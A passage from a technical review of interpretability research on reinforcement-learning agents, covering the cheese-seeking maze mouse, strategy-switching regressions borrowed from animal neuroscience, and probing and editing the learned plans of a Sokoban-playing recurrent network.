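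The argument against a simple utility function depends on straight-line distance. The agent in the table responds only to the number of steps, so a mouse that behaves differently in two mazes with the same step counts does not have both fixed values for the two goals and a constant discount.

The evidence in the previous section is weak for an effect of the straight-line distance from the decision square to the cheese, but much stronger for an effect of the straight-line distance from the cheese to the corner. The case against the simplest utility function therefore rests mainly on the distance between these two goals.

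The success of the logistic probe is not evidence for shards. A logistic probe sums weighted features whatever agent it is fitted to, so its form would bear some resemblance to a coalition of drives even if the agent had no shards.

### A rival with one utility function

Grietzer and Turner themselves propose a single utility function that could explain both well-supported effects, those of the number of steps to the cheese and the straight-line distance from the cheese to the top-right corner. The agent receives some value every turn, with more the closer it is to that corner and a constant amount added when it shares a square with the cheese. It discounts future value and does not take into account that reaching the cheese ends the episode.

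In an invented example, a turn at the corner is worth 1 and a turn on the cheese is worth 0.8 + 1/(1 + D), where D is the straight-line distance from the cheese to the corner. Both goals are 10 steps away, and anything the agent collects on the way doesn't count. If D is 3, a turn on the cheese is worth 1.05 and the agent goes for the cheese. If D is 9, it is worth 0.90 and the agent goes for the corner, even though both goals are still 10 steps away. The number of steps also matters, because with γ = 0.95, one extra step to the cheese when D is 3 lowers 1.05 to just under 1 and the agent goes for the corner.

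Grietzer and Turner doubt that functions of this kind would match detailed data, but they did not try fitting one. Such a function leaves unexplained the effect of the straight-line distance from the mouse to the cheese, but the evidence for that effect is the weakest. The regressions therefore count against the simplest utility function but do not rule out a slightly more complicated one.

They also argue that shards may give a simpler description. A utility function that fits the mouse's behavior might have to set the value of the cheese in each maze from a strange mixture of distances, whereas "similar to training" is a single idea. This is a fair point, but their own rival utility function takes only four short assumptions to state, so it is too early to say that any adequate one would be contrived.

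### Would a more capable agent do the same?

One commenter on the post objected that little could be learned about more capable agents from such a weak network, and expected a description in terms of one goal to become simpler and more accurate as performance improved. Turner replied that the network reached the cheese in nearly every training episode, and that a version with a quarter of the channels in each layer also learned to do so. Lack of capacity was therefore an unlikely explanation.

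The commenter offered an even bet that a medium or large version of DreamerV3, a reinforcement learning algorithm that also learns a model of its environment, would reach the cheese in over 90% of test mazes. Turner said this result would be somewhat surprising. The commenter also predicted that placing the cheese in the bottom right as well as the top right during training would produce an agent that nearly always found it. Turner expected many small changes of this sort to make little difference, because even a network trained with cheese anywhere in the top-right 15 × 15 squares sometimes went to the corner. Turner thought scattering the cheese over 25 random squares of the maze was more promising.

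Neither ran these experiments in the exchange. The results would show how often training produces an agent with mixed behaviour, which matters for how far the maze findings generalise, but would not settle how best to describe the existing network. If an agent always reaches the cheese, researchers have no choices between goals to explain.

### Choices at many squares of one maze

Better evidence would come from recording what the policy does throughout a maze. An agent with fixed values V₁ for the cheese and V₂ for the corner prefers the cheese when V₁γⁿ > V₂γᵐ, which is the same as

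n − m < ln(V₁/V₂) / ln(1/γ)

The right-hand side is the same at every square. With each step the mouse takes from the decision square towards the corner, n rises by one and m falls by one, so the preference for the corner grows steadily. Without randomness, such an agent never turns back. An agent with the more complicated utility function above doesn't turn back either, because with a constant discount rate the best plan stays best as the agent carries it out.

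A mouse with shards might turn back. Suppose the route to the corner passes close to the cheese, but on the other side of a wall, and the cheese shard strengthens as the mouse's straight-line distance to the cheese shrinks. As the mouse approaches the wall, the cheese shard becomes dominant, and the mouse turns round to take the long route to the cheese. That route first increases its straight-line distance from the cheese, so the shard weakens and the mouse turns round again. Its ranking of the two goals depends on where it is standing, which economists call dynamic inconsistency.

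Grietzer and Turner point out that researchers cannot determine this from decision squares alone, because those data cover only one moment in each maze. But a researcher can place the mouse on any open square and record the policy's action probabilities, which the team already draws as arrows over the maze. Turner reports that the arrows show a local attraction to the cheese in networks trained on various cheese regions. A discounting agent would also be attracted to cheese a few steps away, so the most informative squares are close to the cheese in a straight line but many steps from it.

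Reversals at such squares would be strong evidence against any fixed utility function with a constant discount if they happened too often to be random slips. A lack of reversals would be weaker evidence for such a function, because several drives could settle into a consistent ranking that looks like one utility function from the outside.

### Regressions whose weights switch

Neuroscientists have a similar problem with animals, and some have dealt with it by building discrete strategies into the regression and checking whether it predicts better. *Mice alternate between discrete strategies during perceptual decision-making* (Ashwood, Roy and colleagues, 2022) analysed 37 mice that turned a wheel to report whether a striped pattern was on the left or the right of a screen. Mice sometimes err even when the pattern is easy to see. The classic explanation is that a mouse ignores the pattern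 on a fixed share of trials, scattered at random. The paper tested whether these errors instead come in runs, during which the mouse follows a different strategy.

Their model is a GLM-HMM, a generalized linear model combined with a hidden Markov model. The first part is the logistic probe described earlier, but with a separate set of weights wₖ for each hidden state k:

P(right | x, state k) = 1 / (1 + e^(−wₖ·x))

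The inputs x are the contrast and side of the pattern, a constant for side bias, the previous choice, and the side on which the previous pattern appeared. The second part is a table of probabilities Aⱼₖ for moving from state j on one trial to state k on the next. Researchers observe only the patterns and choices, so they have to infer the states.

Ashwood and colleagues fit the model by expectation-maximisation, which alternates between two steps. They first hold the weights and the table fixed and calculate how probable each state is on every trial. They then refit each state's regression, counting each trial in proportion to the probability of that state, and update the table. Each round improves the fit or leaves it unchanged, but the procedure can stop at a solution that is only locally best, so they ran it from 20 starting points for each number of states.

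An invented example shows how the first step tells a run of errors from an isolated one. Suppose a mouse has an engaged state, in which it errs on 5% of easy trials, and a left-biased state, in which it errs on 80% of easy trials with the pattern on the right. It stays in its current state with probability 0.95. Before an easy trial on the right, the probability that it is engaged is 0.86. If it then turns left, this becomes

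(0.86 × 0.05) / (0.86 × 0.05 + 0.14 × 0.80) ≈ 0.28

A second error of the same kind lowers the probability to 0.03, while a correct choice raises it back to 0.67. The full calculation also uses later trials, so an error followed by many correct choices will look like a slip.

### How many strategies?

Ashwood and colleagues compared models on held-out sessions, because adding states never worsens a model's fit to its training data. The three-state model beat both a single regression and the classic model in all 37 mice. On average, its predictions were 4.2 percentage points more accurate than those of the single regression, which was right 78% of the time. Most mice had an engaged state, in which the pattern largely determined the choice, and two states biased towards the left and the right. One mouse chose correctly 90% of the time when engaged and about 60% of the time in each biased state.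 The median mouse stayed engaged for about 24 trials at a time, and mice changed state at least once in 83% of the 90-trial sessions.

Ashwood and colleagues chose three states partly because the result was simpler to interpret, although prediction continued to improve slightly with four and five. The data are stronger evidence for sustained changes in behaviour than for any exact number of strategies.

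A discrete model could also fit a gradual drift by dividing it into separate states. To test this, Ashwood and colleagues compared the three-state model with PsyTrack, a regression whose weights drift slightly from trial to trial, and found that the three-state model predicted better for every mouse. They then simulated mice with discrete states and mice with drifting weights. On the simulated mice with drifting weights, the two models scored about equally, so the discrete model's clear advantage on real mice is unlikely to be a built-in bias. This is good evidence against PsyTrack's form of drift, though other gradual models remain possible.

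Such comparisons depend on the order of the choices. Ashwood and colleagues give an example in which a three-state model and the classic model produce indistinguishable curves of choice against stimulus strength, even though errors come in long runs in the first and are scattered in the second. The maze regressions also lack information about order, because they pool one choice from each of thousands of unrelated mazes.

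### When an average hides a switch

*Dynamic reinforcement learning reveals time-dependent shifts in strategy during reward learning* (Venditto, Miller and colleagues, 2024) shows how a regression with fixed weights can make switching between strategies look like a constant mixture of them. The simulated agent had three states: in one it mostly planned from past rewards, in another it mostly repeated earlier choices, and in the third it favoured one side. Fitting a model with fixed weights to its choices gave a constant mixture of the three tendencies, with planning and repetition about equally strong. A three-state model recovered the separate strategies and roughly when each was active.

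They then applied the method to 20 rats that chose between two ports, each of which usually led to a particular second port that might give a reward. The rats tended to start a session by exploring, then exploit what they had learned, and end less engaged. Adding states improved the fit up to four, but Venditto and colleagues also chose three because the fourth differed too much between animals.

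To check that the states were more than a convenient summary, they tested the states against data the model had not used. The states explained about 2% of the variation in the rats' pauses between trials, beyond what elapsed session time explained. They also predicted differences in how neurons in the orbitofrontal cortex, a region involved in evaluating outcomes, responded to expected value. A reviewer of the paper's first version complained that it switched between describing behaviour and claiming that separate controllers compete in the brain. The reviewer also doubted that the model could isolate the more gradual shifts in neural responses to reward.

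A hidden-state model can predict choices well even if its states don't correspond to mechanisms. *Diurnal rhythms of choice*, a study of rats, compares a GLM-HMM with a model in which evidence accumulates until the animal decides. The two models yielded similar states and predicted choices about equally well, although they describe different processes within each state.

### From animals to artificial agents

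Ashwood and colleagues' model has constant switching probabilities, so it cannot represent a situation that triggers a switch, but later models can. *Identifying the factors governing internal state switches during nonstationary sensory decision-making* uses a second set of regressions to predict changes of state in mice, and finds two engaged and two disengaged states. The mice preferred left-biased strategies during blocks of trials in which the pattern was usually on the left, and right-biased strategies during blocks in which it was usually on the right. In *State-switching navigation strategies in C. elegans are beneficial for chemotaxis* (2025), a two-state model with switches driven by sensory input fits the worm's movements better than the alternatives. A separate reinforcement learning model indicates that such switching helps the worm climb a chemical gradient.

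No one seems to have published a GLM-HMM fitted to an artificial agent. The nearest equivalent is *Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis* (Simmons-Edler, Badman and Rajan, 2026), which trained agents with memory to find food and water and avoid predators in ForageWorld, a simulated 96 × 96 grid, and divided their paths into segments. In each new arena, an agent first looped out from its starting point and back, and later moved mostly straight between food patches it had already found. A regression on its visits showed that it preferred patches it had visited recently and patches that had yielded more food.

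Simmons-Edler and colleagues describe this as a transition from exploration to exploitation, but a fixed rule such as "go to the best known patch, or explore if none is good enough" would also produce loops early on and direct trips later. Their regression on patch visits cannot distinguish the two explanations, because it has no weights that switch with a hidden state. A natural next step would be to compare it on held-out episodes with a version whose weights do switch.

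A GLM-HMM would suit some artificial agents better than others. The maze network has no memory, so it cannot carry a mode from one step to the next. If it has modes at all, the current picture must determine which one is active, so a suitable model would make the state depend on the picture alone. Persistent hidden states are more plausible in agents with memory, such as the one that revises its plans in Sokoban. Unlike with a mouse, researchers can also return an artificial agent to exactly the same situation and run it again, so they do not have to infer everything from a single sequence of choices.

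### Scoring an agent's preferences

If an agent has one stable set of values, a single ranking should predict its choices between many pairs of goals. Brown and Young tested this on their 108 agents, each of which had learned to reach one coloured shape, or two in succession. They placed each agent in mazes containing two objects and ran 100 episodes for each of the 276 possible pairs of 24 objects. Some of the colours and shapes had never appeared in training.

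They gave each object a score, as chess ratings do for players, with

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(score of A − score of B)))

This assumption is demanding because it links pairs that share no episodes. If an agent chooses A over B with odds of 3 to 1 and B over C with odds of 2 to 1, the assumption requires it to choose A over C with odds of 6 to 1. Brown and Young fitted the scores to three quarters of the data, and the scores correctly predicted which object the agent would reach more often in 89.73% of the held-out pairs.

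Nothing in training required such consistency, so this is substantial evidence for stable preferences. But the agents could still have context-activated drives. Each preference is an average over 100 mazes with the objects in random places, so an agent that always went for the nearer object within some range could still have a consistent average ranking. A drive towards red things and another towards crosses would also produce orderly scores. The measure also ignores how strong each preference is.

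### Predicting preferences from training history

Brown and Young also propose a method, latent policy gradients, that predicts these preferences from an agent's training alone. It replaces the network's 4.8 million parameters with ten numbers, one for each of the four colours and six shapes an object can have. An object's value is a weighted sum of the numbers for its features. The method simulates training by changing these numbers in whatever direction makes the rewarded object more likely to be chosen, until that object's value reaches a set target. A second stage of training starts from the numbers the first stage produced.

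A simplified example shows what follows from this. Suppose all features are equally easy to learn, all values start at 0, and the target is 4. Training on a red cross raises "red" to 2 and "cross" to 2. If the next goal is a black cross, its value is already 2, and the missing 2 is divided equally between its features:

| After training on | Red | Black | Cross |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red cross | 2 | 0 | 2 |
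| Red cross, then black cross | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Black cross, then red cross | 1 | 2 | 3 |

Red keeps its value through a stage that never rewards it. Black ends up with a value of 1, rather than the 2 it would have gained in a single stage, because "cross" already supplies part of the required value. The preference between red and black depends on the order of training. Brown and Young observed all three effects in the real agents.

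The full method also estimates how easily the network learns each feature and how much training on one feature affects another. It has 57 parameters, shared by 298 agents, some of which trained with a distracting object in the maze. It predicted preferences better than the alternatives Brown and Young tried, including one that considered only the last stage of training. When fitted only to agents with one stage of training, it still predicted the preferences of agents with two. A version that ignored the order of the stages did almost as well, so order does affect preferences but accounts for little of the overall variation. Brown and Young used one type of network and trained each agent only once, so the feature strengths may not carry over to other systems.

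A regression on a finished agent can show that it prefers red objects to black ones. With the training history, a researcher can also explain why the agent has this preference and predict it before anyone tests the agent.

### Development that behaviour does not reveal

Training can also change a network without changing what it does. In *Interpreting Reinforcement Learning Agents with Susceptibilities*, Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues (2026) return to the mouse that first moves up or left at random, then heads for the top-left corner, and finally goes straight to the cheese. They argue that studying the policy alone misses part of this development.

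They first estimate how complex each layer of the network is. To do this, they sample many parameter settings close to the trained ones and measure how much the agent's regret, its shortfall from the best possible return, rises when that layer's parameters vary. A susceptibility is the rate at which a layer's estimated complexity would change if one starting arrangement of mouse and cheese became slightly more common in training. The network presumably processes arrangements with similar susceptibilities in similar ways.

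In the first stage the policy ignores the picture, yet the susceptibilities already differ between arrangements. Much of this difference may reflect where the policy can earn reward, since moving up and left reaches the cheese from some positions and never from others. A small group of arrangements, with the cheese next to the top-left corner and the mouse on the top row or in the left column, is harder to explain this way. The policy earns no reward in them, but their susceptibilities still stand out.

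When Elliott and colleagues removed these arrangements from training, the share of runs that reached the final stage fell from 91.4% to 67.0%. Removing the mirror-image arrangements near the opposite corner reduced it only to 89.0%. The susceptibilities had therefore identified situations that affected later learning, even though the policy behaved identically in all of them at the time.

During the final stage the policy hardly changes, but across ten runs the spread of the susceptibilities shrank to about a fifth of its initial size, and the estimated complexity of the network fell. At the start of this stage the arrangements form two clusters. One contains mostly those that the corner-seeking policy could already handle, and the other contains the rest. Elliott and colleagues suggest that the network at first has a simple routine for the arrangements that policy could handle and a more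 complex one for the others, and gradually merges the two. The mouse takes a shortest path to the cheese either way, so even complete records of its choices would not show whether it has one routine or two.

Tests that edit the network's activations give this idea partial support. Edits in directions that the susceptibilities had singled out had to be larger than edits in other directions to turn the mouse away from the cheese. But this difference was larger in runs that skipped the corner-seeking stage, the opposite of what we would expect if the simple routine were left over from that stage. The difference also persisted to the end of training, when the clusters had mostly disappeared. Elliott and colleagues cannot yet explain either result.

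## Reading plans from the activations of a Sokoban agent

A Sokoban agent's plans are fairly easy to find inside its network, unlike the mouse's routines. The agent builds a plan in memory, and linear probes can decode much of it, one square of the board at a time.

### The puzzle and the network

In Sokoban, an agent walks around a small grid and pushes four boxes onto four targets. It can push a box but not pull it, so pushing one into a corner can make the level unsolvable. Finishing a level usually earns a reward of 10. The agent also receives 1 for each box it pushes onto a target, -1 for each box it pushes off a target, and -0.1 for every step.

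The agent is a Deep Repeated ConvLSTM (DRC), introduced in *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning* (Guez, Mirza and colleagues, 2019). It is model-free, meaning its designers gave it neither a simulator of the game nor a search procedure. This version has three layers, each with a memory that holds 32 numbers for every square of the board. Convolutional filters update these numbers, so information spreads mainly from each square to its neighbours. The network runs through its layers three times before every move, and each run is called a tick.

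Guez and colleagues argued from behaviour alone that DRC agents plan. The agents needed relatively little training data, coped with levels that had extra boxes, and solved more levels when the researchers made them stand still for a few steps before starting. But an agent with a large enough collection of rules of thumb might behave this way without planning.

### Labels taken from the agent's own future

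Bush and colleagues looked for the plan in the memory of a DRC that had trained for 250 million steps. They gave every square of the board two labels. One is the direction of the next box push, as described earlier, and the other is the direction from which the agent will next step onto the square. A label is NEVER if its event does not happen in the rest of the episode.

Suppose the agent will push a box right from square A to square B, then up from B onto a target at C. The box labels are RIGHT for A, UP for B and NEVER for C. Once the box has left A, the label for A becomes NEVER, unless the agent will later push another box off A.

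The researchers can fill in these labels only after the episode ends, so the labels record what the agent went on to do, which may differ from the best solution. A probe that predicts them well must also predict the agent's mistakes.

Each probe reads the 32 numbers that one layer stores at one square and chooses among five labels, which takes 32 × 5 = 160 weights. The same weights apply to every square. Bush and colleagues fitted the probes to 3,000 episodes and tested them on 1,000 episodes in different levels. For comparison, they fitted similar probes to the raw observation, which records only what is on each square. Averaging their published scores for the five labels gives these values of macro F1:

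| What the probe reads | Agent's direction | Box direction |
|---|---|---|
| Observation, one square | 0.23 | 0.25 |
| Observation, 3 × 3 squares | 0.46 | 0.52 |
| Layer 1, one square | 0.80 | 0.87 |
| Layer 2, one square | 0.86 | 0.93 |
| Layer 3, one square | 0.85 | 0.87 |
| Layer 2, 3 × 3 squares | 0.89 | 0.95 |

Letting a probe read a patch of nine squares instead of one roughly doubles its score on the observation but adds only two or three points on layer 2. The network has evidently gathered information from elsewhere on the board and stored the result at the square it concerns. A probe with 160 weights could not have computed that result from the observation.

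These scores alone do not show that the memory contains a plan. The agent usually pushes a box right when an empty target is just to its right, so a probe could predict some pushes correctly even if the network encoded only "target on the right". Testing whether the labels form a plan requires looking at the whole board at once and at how the labels change over time.

### Watching a plan change

When Bush and colleagues drew the decoded labels as arrows, the arrows tended to form routes from particular boxes to particular targets, often very early in the episode. The routes also changed. In one level, the decoded plan for the first three ticks sent two boxes to the same target, which was the only one that one of the boxes could reach. By the fifth tick, the arrows for the other box led to a different target. The agent moves only after every third tick, so most of this change took place within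 the first two steps of the episode, and a record of its moves would show only the final assignment.

In other levels, the first decoded route ran through a corridor that the agent could not use, and a longer route replaced it a few ticks later. When the researchers added a wall across a planned route during play, the arrows shifted to another route in all five levels they illustrate. When they instead removed a wall to open a shortcut, the arrows switched to the shortcut in three levels and stayed on the old route in two. Bush and colleagues suggest that the network may treat some routes as finished and stop working on them.

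These are selected examples, mostly from levels designed to make plans easy to see, and there is no count of how often such revisions happen. Calling the revisions "evaluation" is also an interpretation. A bad route may disappear because the network has predicted its consequences, or because it was a crude first guess that further processing would have overwritten anyway.

Stronger evidence comes from thinking steps, in which the agent has to stand still while its network keeps running. Bush and colleagues gave the agent five thinking steps, or 15 ticks, at the start of 1,000 episodes. The probes' macro F1 rose over the 15 ticks, so the decoded plan came closer to what the agent later did. Some of this rise may be due to poor decoding in the first ticks, because the probes were fitted to activations from whole episodes and the activations in those ticks are unusual.

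The researchers also ran a test that does not depend on the probe. They built levels in which the obvious first push blocks the entrance to a corridor, with another box and target at the far end. If the agent works backwards from the far end, longer corridors should require more thinking time. To solve at least half of the levels, the agent needed no thinking steps for the shortest corridors (2 squares), two for corridors of 10 squares and three for corridors of 14. In the illustrated levels with the longest corridors, the decoded path grew backwards from the far end during the thinking steps. When it reached the entrance, the planned first push changed.

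### Steering the agent onto a longer route

To test whether the agent uses the decoded plan, Bush and colleagues edited it. If g is the set of 32 numbers at a square and wₖ is the probe's weight vector for label k, the edit is

g′ = g + wₖ

This raises the probe's score for label k at that square. The researchers applied the edit in levels that can be solved by a short or a long route, where the agent normally takes the short one. They added the vector for NEVER to every square of the short route, and at the start of the long route they added the vector for the direction leading along it. They counted an edit as successful only if the agent then solved the level by the long route.

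In one set of 200 levels, the agent itself had two paths to the boxes. In another 200, it could push one of the boxes along two routes. The comparison edits used vectors from untrained, randomly initialised probes, scaled to a similar length:

| Layer edited | Agent's path, probe vectors | Agent's path, random vectors | Box route, probe vectors | Box route, random vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
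| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

Success rates varied widely among the random probes. In layer 3, the five random probes averaged 27.8% on the agent's path, with a standard deviation of 37.9 points, so at least one of them must have succeeded in roughly 70% of levels or more. Because only two paths are available, almost any disturbance along the short one may sometimes send the agent down the other. The result for box routes in layer 3 is therefore more convincing than the more striking 98.8%, because random probes hardly ever produced the long route there (4.1%, with a standard deviation of 5.4 points).

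Bush and colleagues also used edits to improve the agent's play. Without thinking steps, the agent solved none of 200 levels similar to the corridor levels. Adding one or two arrows to its memory, such as one for entering the corridor, let it solve levels it otherwise failed. In layer 2, editing the agent's path was highly successful, but editing the box's direction worked no better than adding random vectors. In layer 3, editing the box's direction was much more successful than editing the agent's path. Yet box direction is most decodable in layer 2, so the layer where a probe decodes a label best need not be the layer where editing that label has the most effect.

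Bush and colleagues also saved a snapshot of the network every million steps for the first 50 million steps of training. They fitted new probes to each snapshot, because the labels depend on how the agent behaves at that stage. They counted how many of 1,000 medium-difficulty levels each snapshot solved with five thinking steps but not without them. Snapshots whose probes had higher macro F1 gained more from thinking time, and the correlation was strong.

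This correlation is weaker evidence than the edits. All the snapshots come from one training run, during which many abilities improved together, so two abilities may be correlated even if neither depends on the other. In a second, more specific comparison, the snapshots whose decoded plans improved most during the thinking steps also tended to solve the most additional levels when given those steps.

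### A stricter definition and a smaller edit

Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, studied another DRC of the same design, trained for two billion steps. They define a plan simply as a sequence of future actions. A network causally represents its plan if a simple model m, such as a logistic regression, meets two conditions. The first is prediction:

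aₖ ≈ m(zₜ, sₖ)

Here zₜ is the network's current memory, sₖ is a situation that may arise later, and aₖ is the action the agent will take in that situation. The second condition is that changing zₜ changes the later actions in the way m predicts. This definition combines two of the four claims set out at the start, that the information is decodable and that the policy uses it.

Their edit also differs from the one Bush and colleagues used. Adding wₖ raises the probe's score by the same amount at every square, whether or not the score is already high. Taufeeque and colleagues instead choose a target score α and make the smallest change to the activations that reaches it. For activations h and a probe vector p,

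h′ = h + p · max(0, α − h·p) / ‖p‖²

where h·p is the probe's current score and ‖p‖² is the sum of the squares of p's entries. Suppose h = (1, 1), p = (2, 1) and α = 13. The current score is 2 + 1 = 3, which is 10 short of the target, and ‖p‖² is 5. The edit therefore adds 10/5 = 2 copies of p, giving h′ = (5, 3), with a score of 10 + 3 = 13. Adding p once would have raised the score only to 8. If h had been (6, 2), its score would already have been 14 and the formula would have left it alone. For probes with several labels, the researchers also set the scores of the competing labels to zero.

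They then tested the edits on standard levels from the hard set, which an agent cannot solve by greedily pushing each box to the nearest target. The causal effect is the share of cases in which an edit changed the agent's action as intended:

| What the probe predicts | F1 | Average effect | Best-case effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direction of each box | 86.4 | 49.3% | 82.5% |
| Direction of the agent | 72.3 | 7.1% | 20.7% |
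| Which box the agent moves next | 74.2 | 5.5% | 15.1% |
| Which target it fills next | 54.3 | 4.6% | 13.2% |

The average effect for box direction is substantial, since the edits were meant to make the agent take alternative moves in difficult levels, and many of those moves would have been bad. Taufeeque and colleagues noticed that the edits seemed to fail when the new direction would have left a box stuck, so they added the best-case measure, which tries all three alternative directions and counts a success if any of them works.

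Three tries would raise the success rate whatever caused the failures. If each try succeeded independently at the average rate, at least one would succeed in 87%, 20%, 16% and 13% of cases for the four probes. The best-case column is close to these figures, so it does not by itself support the explanation about stuck boxes.

### Why a good prediction may give little control

The probe for the next box has an F1 of 74.2, not far below the 86.4 for box direction, but its average effect is only about a ninth as large. The F1 scores are not strictly comparable, because the next-box probe gives a yes or no for each square and the box-direction probe chooses among five labels. Even so, one could not predict such a large difference in effect from the scores.

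Suppose, for example, that two numbers in the memory, u and v, are always equal when the network runs normally, but only u affects the next move. A probe that reads v predicts the move perfectly. Editing the memory along the probe's direction changes v but not u, so the agent makes the same move as before. A probe fitted with an L1 penalty could read either number, as with the overlapping distances in the maze regressions.

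A probe may also identify the next box from activations that the network uses for other purposes. The agent's path and planned pushes often reveal which box comes next, so the probe could infer it even if the network never computes it.

A small effect can also come from an incomplete edit. Taufeeque and colleagues changed the activations only at the square of the relevant box, target or agent, so the activations at other squares still encoded the old plan. They suggest that this contradiction may explain some failures. It may also explain why the agent often went back to a better plan once they stopped editing.

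The effect of editing the agent's planned direction depends on the situation. In a level with one box and two equally good paths, the unedited agent took three steps to the right, came back and went left. When the researchers edited its planned direction at the start, it kept to the path they had chosen. In levels with more options, editing the planned pushes guided the agent more effectively. The agent's own path seems to matter mainly when the plan for the boxes doesn't determine it, so the 7.1% average includes many situations in which the edited information doesn't matter.

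### Walking in circles

The probes also helped to explain why the DRC sometimes paces, walking in a small cycle and returning to where it started without touching a box. Each step reduces its reward by 0.1, and the cycle leaves the board unchanged. An observer might call this a switch between two strategies, or just a defect.

Taufeeque and colleagues suspected that pacing gives the network time to finish its plan before it makes an irreversible push. Most cycles start in the first five steps of a level, when thinking time is most useful. On hard levels, the decoded box plan had an F1 of 51.1% at the start of a cycle and 68.1% at comparable steps without one. During cycles, the F1 improved by 0.96 percentage points per step and the plan grew by 2.03 squares per step, compared with 0.60 points and 1.37 squares elsewhere.

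These figures fit the explanation, but the researchers matched the two groups by the number of steps since the start of the level, not by the quality of the plan. A plan that starts 17 points lower has more room to improve, so a faster gain might reflect only the worse start.

Changing the agent's situation gave better evidence. Forcing it to take six thinking steps at the start of a level removed about 75% of the early cycles. In another test, the researchers made the agent stand still when it was about to begin a cycle, for as many steps as the cycle would have taken. In at least 60% of levels, it then followed the path it had originally taken after the cycle for 30 steps or more. If the movement itself had been useful, replacing it with waiting would have changed the later path more often.

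They also trained new networks that could choose to stand still, with a penalty of between 0.05 and 0.1 per step. The agents stood still more often when the penalty was smaller, but the total number of steps spent waiting or pacing stayed roughly constant. The agent therefore seems to pace to gain time, and to stand still instead when that carries a smaller penalty, although some cycles are probably accidents.

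The memory contains no obvious sign of a "pacing mode". A probe for whether the agent was in a cycle reached an F1 of only 31.0%, against 12.8% for always answering yes. The network may encode such a mode in a form that a linear probe cannot read. But pacing could also arise without one, if an unfinished plan makes harmless moves more probable than pushes. An apparent change of strategy could then reflect different stages of a single process.

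### Does the agent search?

Both groups agree that the DRC has a plan in memory and acts on it, but they gave different descriptions of how it arrives at the plan. Bush and colleagues thought the growing arrows resembled a parallel bidirectional search, with routes extending forwards from boxes and backwards from targets at the same time. Taufeeque and colleagues concluded, with low confidence, that the network does not search by generating several plans and choosing the one with the highest value.

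This disagreement is partly about definitions. Bush and colleagues say an agent plans if it forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and lets them influence its actions. An agent that repeatedly repairs a single plan could meet this definition. Taufeeque and colleagues use "search" only for a process that compares competing complete or partial plans and selects the best.

They looked for such a comparison and did not find one. A probe on a whole layer's memory explained at least 97.7% of the variance in the network's estimate of future reward, but it could probably do so by counting the squares on the agent's planned path, since every step carries a penalty. Probes on single squares did worse, and their output showed no sign of separate values for separate plans. The thinking time a level required also did not track the number of positions that A*, a standard search algorithm,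 had to examine to solve it.

The probes were poorly suited to detecting rival plans. A direction probe outputs one prediction per square, so if the memory contains two routes for the same box, the picture of arrows shows only the stronger direction where the routes diverge. When one plan replaces another in the picture, the new plan may already have been in the memory.

### What the weights added

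In *Interpreting learned search*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) then examined the weights of the network from the 2024 study. Each layer of the network has 32 numbers for every square, and each of these numbers, taken across all squares, forms a map of the board called a channel. They inspected all 96 channels by hand and found that 59 carry parts of the plan, which they called path channels. In a path channel for pushing boxes right, a high activation at a square means the agent will push a box right from there.

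This largely confirms what the probes had shown, since the probes had been combining information from these channels. To test the channels' importance, the researchers replaced their contents with what the network would have computed from the previous observation alone, which removes older memories. This lowered the share of levels solved by 57.6% for the 59 path channels and by 10.5% for the other 37. The groups differ in size, but replacing the contents of a random 37 path channels still lowered the share by 41.3%.

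Editing the channels directly also controlled the agent better than editing along the probes' directions. On the best-case measure, the success rate was 86.3% against 82.5% for box movement, and 53.2% against 20.7% for the agent's movement. The agent therefore relies on its planned path more than the probe's low score had suggested.

The channels also hold later moves that the probes' labels leave out. The labels record only the next push from each square, but two boxes may have to pass through the same square in different directions. Short-term channels hold moves for about the next 10 steps, while long-term channels hold moves up to about 50 steps ahead. Once the first box has passed, the second move shifts from a long-term channel to a short-term one, and only then can a probe for the next push detect it.

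The weights also show how the plan grows. The network first places short pieces of route beside boxes and targets. Small filters then copy the activation from each square to the next in the same direction, and weaker filters start turns. Some of these filters extend routes forwards from boxes and others backwards from targets, as Bush and colleagues had inferred from the arrows.

Walls produce negative activations, and the same filters carry these back along a route, weakening the route and letting an alternative grow. To test this, the researchers made the negative values positive in cases where a planned move was about to become inactive. This kept the move active 85.1% of the time in the long-term channels but only 48.9% of the time in the short-term channels, perhaps because negative activations have other functions there.

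Contrary to the earlier impression, the network can hold more than one plan at a time. In a level with two equally good routes for one box, both were active at first. The short-term channels for different directions inhibit each other at the same square, so a slightly stronger direction soon suppresses the others. When the researchers removed the connections between the two directions, both routes stayed active. This inhibition shows how one decoded plan can replace another within a few ticks.

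The agent normally takes short routes because, as its plans grow, shorter routes connect to the target sooner. The choice does not depend on a prediction of reward in the usual sense. In one test, the researchers placed two unfinished routes in the network's memory, one 13 squares long and the other 7, each needing two more squares to reach the target. The network completed both and kept the longer one, because that route's activation was stronger when it reached the target. When the longer route needed three more squares instead of two, the network chose the shorter one.

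Whether this counts as search depends on whether the strength of a route's activation counts as an evaluation of the route. Taufeeque and colleagues now call the strengths analogous to a value function, with good reason, since the strengths carry information about obstacles along the route and determine which route stays active. But the strengths do not measure the reward each route would bring, so the network meets their 2024 definition of search only if that definition is read loosely.

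Their account was also useful for predicting failure. The original network could not solve zigzag levels larger than 15 × 15 squares, and its plan faded from the channels as the route grew longer. When the researchers multiplied the weights that maintain and update the memory by 1.2, the plan stayed active for longer and the network solved zigzag levels up to 25 × 25. They also found similar channels and filters in four more networks trained from different random starting points. The published version of the study, *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, describes the filters as part of a learned model of how each action changes positions on the board.

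The account covers only one type of network in one game, finds no clear meaning for 21 of the 96 channels, and does not explain how the agent decides which box to work on. The agent sometimes carries out part of the plan for one box, moves to another, and then returns to the first. This is the closest its behaviour comes to switching between goals. A probe can predict the next box fairly well, but editing the activations along the probe's direction rarely changes which box the agent chooses.

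## Controls that separate what the policy encodes from what the probe learns

Activations retain much of the information in the network's input, and a probe is a learned function, so any activation probe may compute some or all of its answer from that information instead of decoding an answer the network has already computed. The probe for the Sokoban agent's next box may have done this. Language-model researchers developed most of the controls for this problem around 2019 and 2020, and studies from 2026 still use them, adapted to agents and long chains of text.

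### The input may already determine the answer

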